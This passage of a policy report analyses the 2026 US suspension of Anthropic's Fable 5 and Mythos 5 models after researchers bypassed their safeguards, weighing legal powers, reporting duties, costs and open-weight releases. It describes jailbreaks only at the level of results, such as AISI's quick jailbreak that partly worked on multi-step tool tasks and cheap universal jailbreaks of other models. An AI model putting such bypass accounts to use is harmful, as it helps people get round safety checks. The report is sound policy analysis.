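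A developer that thinks an order is mistaken has limited ways to contest it. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual court review of agency decisions, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers. The letters are also normally secret, which makes sense when a letter names a suspected weapons buyer, but much less sense when millions of people have just lost a product and want to know why. Just Security urged the department to publish the threat it was addressing and what a company had to do about it. It added that the government might have no alternative to such private orders unless it was willing to consider wider safety rules for AI.

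### The executive order and the bills in Congress

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 left this gap open, because the early access it called for was voluntary and the order expressly avoided creating a licence requirement. It also praised the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models through other means.

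Members of Congress have since proposed giving the government explicit power to block dangerous models. None of the proposals had become law by 4 December 2026, when the AI policy publication Transformer compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating models, and would leave stricter state laws in place.

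| Proposal | Sponsor | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for some harms that models cause, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

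A regulator with this power could act against a domestic danger directly instead of treating it as an export. It could also apply the same test to every developer, which would address the complaint that the administration singled out Anthropic. But placing the regulator in the Commerce Department would leave it under the same kind of political leadership that issued the June order. How well it worked would depend on what evidence the law required to block a model and whether a developer could appeal quickly. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also not take effect for 18 months, by which time developers would probably have replaced today's models several times.

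### The European Commission's power to recall a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it may ask a developer to bring a model into line with the law, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply with its request up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The procedure still gives a developer more protection than Anthropic had in June. The Commission can obtain information and test the model itself, and it may begin with a structured dialogue. If the developer offers during that dialogue to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter without a withdrawal. The developer can also challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

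This procedure suits a persistent weakness better than an emergency. It would be far too slow to stop an attacker who needed only one answer from a newly jailbroken model the same day.

### Duties to report incidents

Regulators can act on a bypass only if they know about it. California and the EU both require developers to report serious incidents, with shorter deadlines for more urgent ones.

| Where | What the developer must report | Deadline |
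|---|---|---|
| California | An incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

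Anthropic gave California's 15-day rule as one of its reasons for supporting the bill. The company had argued that it would formalize what many developers were already doing.

Developers would probably not have to report most jailbreaks. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, deaths or injuries after somebody steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and certain dangerous deception by the model. A catastrophic risk generally means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Amazon's researchers found flaws in test software and hurt nobody, so on the public facts Anthropic would not have had to report their finding in California. The European reporting deadlines likewise start from harm or a serious breach, and a jailbreak that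 has not yet caused damage may involve neither.

This leaves a gap for the bypasses a government would most want to hear about early. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could exist for weeks before it caused a reportable injury, and a report would then come too late to do much for the victims. Anthropic's promise to warn US officials promptly about significant jailbreaks covers some of these cases, but it is one company's voluntary commitment, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant.

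## What a suspension gains and what it costs

Suspending a hosted model immediately stops every use of a bypass, including uses that the developer has not noticed. It also stops all legitimate use. Whether a suspension is worthwhile depends on how much harm people would have done with the bypass while engineers worked on a fix, and on what customers lose during the suspension.

### What the June suspension prevented

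The suspension prevented anyone from using the Amazon technique on Fable 5 for 19 days, and Anthropic trained its new classifier during that time. The benefit was probably small. Nobody has shown publicly that anyone used the technique against a real target, and an attacker could have got the same exploit from any of the eight other models in Anthropic's comparison tests.

The suspension also gave Anthropic, Amazon and the government time to review the report. They could have done most of the review with the model running, but there was another reason for concern besides Amazon's finding. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes a post by Xander Davies of AISI about his team's attack on Fable 5. Within a few hours, the team had a jailbreak that got malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes worked for several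 steps of a task in which the model used tools. This was closer to a universal jailbreak than anything in Amazon's report. Anthropic's announcement of the repair gives no result for AISI's jailbreak.

A suspension also shows other developers that they can lose a product if its safeguards are weak. When Fable 5 returned, Katie Moussouris complained in Luta Security's second article that every US model was now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid export controls. If she is right, other developers had noticed the suspension. But the government had suspended one of the best-protected models. Four weeks after Fable 5 came back, FAR.AI reported universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that cost under $300 each, and both models stayed online. A developer could reasonably conclude that good relations with officials matter more than good safeguards.

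### Customers and cloud services

Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Probably far fewer people had used it, since it had been available for only three days.

Amazon's cloud service said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, describes companies whose tools for reviewing code, analysing documents or serving customers started returning errors without notice. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight during vital research. None of these accounts includes a count of failed products or lost working hours.

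The suspension did limited damage because it came soon after launch. Forrester, a research firm, judged the direct losses small because few businesses had built much on Fable 5 yet, and those that had could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Removing a model after a year in service would be much more disruptive.

Criminals also took advantage of the confusion. *Fable, Claude, and Mythos Ban*, by the security company BforeAI, counts 117 malicious web domains imitating the brands, 61 of them registered between 15 and 21 June. Some targeted people looking for the missing model. The count doesn't show how many people the sites deceived.

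### Where users went

The best public usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an independent study of OpenRouter's traffic, gives these weekly figures.

| Week in June 2026 | Total traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | GLM's share | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 3.4% |
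| 9–15 (Fable 5 launched and withdrawn) | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 4.5% |

Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5% between the second week and the fourth, while total traffic grew by about 10%. The study concludes that GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the share Anthropic lost.

The figures don't establish this. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, and a good new model at a tenth of Fable 5's price would have attracted users anyway. Chinese open models had already grown from about 2% of OpenRouter's usage in mid-2025 to more than half, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026). GLM's starting share was also above zero, since the study's own daily figures show an older GLM model handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June,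 which would be between 1% and 2% of the total. Some of Anthropic's traffic in launch week came from people trying out a new model, so part of it would have disappeared without the order.

The suspension therefore probably explains some of Anthropic's three-point loss, but not all of GLM's gain. OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most, so they may have left faster than a bank or hospital would.

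### Revenue

Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year when Fable 5 launched, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. The investor Tunguz cites data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, in which Fable 5 made up 11% of customers' spending on Anthropic a month after launch. If that share held for all customers, 19 days of Fable 5 would have been worth about $270 million:

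$47 billion × 11% × 19 ÷ 365 ≈ $270 million

The real loss was probably smaller, because many customers would have used an Opus model instead. Opus cost half as much per token, so if every customer had switched to it and used the same number of tokens, Anthropic would have lost about $135 million.

Investors worried more about the precedent. After the order, FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) kept its central forecast of Anthropic's revenue but lowered its estimate of the chance that the company would go public by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. FutureSearch expected most of this damage to reverse if the government lifted the order. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November 2026, about four weeks before the forecast's median date, so the suspension apparently caused no long delay.

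### Lost time for defenders

The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which Alex Stamos organised, argues that defenders need AI to fix flaws in new software and decades of old code before their adversaries find them. The list of signatories grew quickly. Defense One (2026) reported more than 30, including people from Adobe, NVIDIA and Zoom, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 on 16 June. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

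In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos called it "absolutely foolish" to shut down the best tools while China was stockpiling vulnerabilities. This is plausible, but the letter gives no estimate of how many flaws went unfixed. Two of its points also suggest that losing Fable 5 hurt defenders fairly little: many signatories use other models for this work every day, and Fable 5's protections were aggressive enough to be a joke among security professionals on launch day.

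The argument is more convincing for Mythos 5, because its vetted users defend important software and infrastructure. They lost access to the model for at least two weeks.

Some drawbacks remained after the models returned. The new classifier sends more harmless coding work to Opus 4.8, and Moussouris points out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. A small company without a security team may therefore be worse off than before the order, although it probably needs the help more than a bank does.

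Foreign customers also learned that the US government could cut off their access. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners, and two prominent French politicians urged Europeans to support domestic companies such as Mistral AI.

### Whether researchers will keep reporting

A developer can only fix the bypasses it knows about, so a suspension that discourages reports could leave users less safe. Amazon reported a weakness in a model it sold, and within two days it had to withdraw that model from its own customers. Another company in its position might keep quiet or tell only the developer. Officials responded to Moussouris's assessment by calling her a "radical Democrat", and few individual security researchers would want that sort of attention.

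The order could also change what developers build. Security experts told Axios that companies might remove abilities that defenders rely on, to avoid punishment for having them. In *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), the cloud analyst David Linthicum said that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model.

These fears are reasonable, but nobody has published figures showing that reports fell after June. Anthropic opened its public programme for cyber jailbreaks in July, which may have increased reports.

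### A simple test

The following test is this report's own, and leaves out a good deal. A suspension of *T* days pays if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it takes away:

*r* × *H* × (1 − *s*) × *T* > *B* × *T* + *C*

- *r* is the number of harmful uses per day that the bypass enables.
- *H* is the average harm from each one.
- *s* is the share of that harm that attackers could achieve without this model.
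- *B* is the benefit that legitimate users lose each day, after allowing for whatever they use instead.
- *C* is the one-off cost, such as repairing broken products.

This table applies the test to two bypasses, with invented numbers. The costs of suspension are the same in both cases.

| | Narrow bypass that rival models match | Universal bypass that unlocks a unique ability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses per day (*r*) | 50 | 20 |
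| Harm from each (*H*) | $20,000 | $5 million |
| Share achievable elsewhere (*s*) | 98% | 10% |
| Length of suspension (*T*) | 20 days | 20 days |
| Daily benefit lost (*B*) | $5 million | $5 million |
| One-off cost (*C*) | $50 million | $50 million |
| **Harm prevented** | **$400,000** | **$1.8 billion** |
| **Cost of suspension** | **$150 million** | **$150 million** |

Suspending the model over the narrow bypass costs 375 times as much as it saves. A suspension of any other length would also cost more than it saves, because each day costs $5 million and prevents $20,000 of harm.

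For the universal bypass, each day of suspension prevents $90 million of harm. The suspension would still be worthwhile if attackers could achieve 92% of the harm elsewhere. But it would have to last 50 ÷ (90 − 5) ≈ 0.59 days, or about 14 hours, to recover the one-off cost. A developer that could block the technique sooner would do better to leave the model running.

The formula compares a suspension with doing nothing, which is rarely the only alternative. If a developer can retrain a classifier in a day, a 20-day suspension prevents about one day of misuse, and the other 19 days have large downsides and almost no benefit.

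### What the test can't settle

The average harm is very hard to estimate when a bypass has a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Suppose the narrow bypass also adds some chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion during those 20 days. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion and the suspension is clearly worthwhile. At 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $10 million and the suspension is far from worthwhile. The break-even point is about 1 in 6,700. Nobody can measure probabilities this small for a newly discovered jailbreak, so two careful people could use the same formula and reach opposite decisions.

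How much of the misuse blocked by a suspension could still be carried out elsewhere depends on other companies' models and safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others, so everyone's safety depends heavily on the capable models within reach that have the weakest safeguards.

How much those other models help depends on the task. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot on 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs website code, and on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack.

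| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws for which the model gained full control of the target | Not given | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so its help was freely available for the earlier stages of an attack. The value of *s* would therefore be high for those stages but much lower for taking full control of a browser, and a single value for "hacking" would hide this difference. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so an attacker would have needed a bypass to get the same results from them.

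A suspension can protect a unique ability only until other models catch up. Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026) summarises an article in which Bruce Schneier assumes that other frontier models are at most a few months behind Fable and open models less than a year behind.

Some losses are also irreversible. A hospital can't make patient records private again once someone has published them, whereas a programmer who loses access to a model can resume work when it returns. This is a good reason to give extra weight to the harm a suspension could prevent when the evidence is unclear. But a suspension can also do permanent damage if criminals exploit a flaw that a defender would have fixed with the suspended model.

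Suspending a model does not always undo earlier misuse of its answers. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's best outputs. If that is true, withdrawing Fable later could not remove what Kimi K3 had learned from it.

### The case for acting before the danger is clear

On 12 June, officials knew that a trusted company had got past the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking ability, but not how far the technique would reach. If they waited and were wrong, the victims could include banks or power companies, whereas an unnecessary suspension would mostly mean some lost time for customers and some lost money for Anthropic. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said some things were more important than revenue or a company's valuation before a share sale.

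The strongest argument against suspending access as a precaution is that officials could have reduced the uncertainty quickly by having specialists try the technique on harder targets. That would probably have taught them more in a few days than the government learned by arguing with Anthropic about perfect safeguards. A cautious policy also needs a threshold for suspension. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so suspending every model with an unexplained weakness would leave very few available. And if the danger is a wave of AI-assisted attacks, suspension is not clearly the cautious choice, because it takes tools away from defenders.

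A short suspension for testing would have been much easier to justify than the 19-day one. The evidence for continuing the suspension became weak once less capable models had reproduced Amazon's results.

### The case against recalls over narrow findings

Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. Chris Wysopal, who co-founded the security company Veracode and signed the open letter, said the normal response is to tell the company and let it patch the problem. The signers asked for rules based on scientific evaluation that allow appropriate time for repairs and restrict no more than public safety requires.

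This argument has some historical support. In the 1990s, the US treated strong encryption as a munition, according to Scientific American's article on the Fable order. Moussouris says this left browsers and websites with weak encryption, which made data easy to steal. The comparison is imperfect, since encryption mainly protects people while a hacking model can also be used to attack them, but it shows how a rule aimed at foreign adversaries can weaken security at home.

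The government's best reply is that nobody can be sure a finding is narrow when it first arrives. Testers stop when they have enough for a report, and the developer, which has the most evidence, also has the most to lose from a suspension. A company can usually take a few months to fix a flaw in ordinary software because the software's abilities are familiar. A bypass of a frontier model might expose abilities that nobody has fully explored. The fact that every competitor's model has similar weaknesses is also poor evidence that any of them is safe.

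This reply justifies a short deadline and independent testing, but not an indefinite suspension of a model whose reported bypass gives attackers nothing new. Anthropic's argument is limited too, since it would not cover a universal jailbreak, which the company expects somebody to find eventually.

### Partial suspension

A developer can often reduce misuse without removing the whole model. The common ways to do so fail under different conditions.

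| Measure | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off one feature | The bypass needs that feature | Harmful requests look like ordinary use of the product |
| Block one region | The threat or the legal problem is local | Attackers are elsewhere or can hide their location |
| Exclude unverified users | The developer already knows who its important users are | Attackers steal or buy approved accounts, or legitimate users can't get verified in time |

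Switching off a feature would have been difficult with Fable 5, because Amazon's technique relied on ordinary requests to fix code. Programmers often make such requests, so they would have had little use for a product that blocked them.

The June order was meant to be partial, but it failed as a partial measure because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. Dean Ball wrote that people should expect to have to prove their citizenship to use the company's models. Such checks would make future restrictions more precise, but they would require collecting identity documents from ordinary users. The law professor Peter Swire believes the administration really wanted to block everyone, including Americans, in which case the failure of the partial order served the administration's aim.

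Admitting only verified users, the compromise the government chose for Mythos 5 in late June, can be worse than a full suspension when a bypass is very dangerous. In the invented universal case, suppose that verified customers receive 40% of the model's benefit and that their accounts produce only 5% of the misuse. Over 20 days, keeping them online preserves $40 million of benefit but allows $90 million of harm. Their share of the misuse would have to be below about 2% for the benefit to exceed the harm. A criminal with one stolen account could easily push it above that, so verified access works best when the developer watches those accounts closely.

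### Open-weight models and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers cannot use any of these measures once people have downloaded a model's weights, so they have to decide before release whether to limit a dangerous ability.

Moonshot made such a decision with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and from the environments where the model practised tasks, but kept general programming skills. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the company did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts to measure their effect.

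*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test, in which models exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the previous version) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open-weight model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

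The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the model's improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. General programming skill probably explains much of the remaining improvement, since a model that can understand and repair complicated software has most of the skills it needs to attack it.

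Moonshot achieved its stated aim on this test. The uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model, while the released one scored slightly below it. By the cost-benefit test, publishing the weights therefore gave attackers little on these tasks that they couldn't already get from DeepSeek. This standard is modest because a developer can meet it by staying just behind the most capable open model, however dangerous that model is. Someone with enough money and data could also train the missing material back in.

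The company offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service first and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, up to 12 days later. It had left a similar gap with Kimi K3, and AISI and CAISI published their assessment four days before the planned release of K3's weights. During this gap, a developer can still withdraw the model or delay releasing the weights if testers find something alarming. Twelve days is a short time for testing, though, and the developer can't undo the release once the weights are published.

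Suspending a hosted model can also achieve less as open-weight models get stronger. AISI has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. As that gap narrows, attackers lose less when a developer takes its model offline, and legitimate customers have more reason to move to an open-weight model that no developer or government can switch off.
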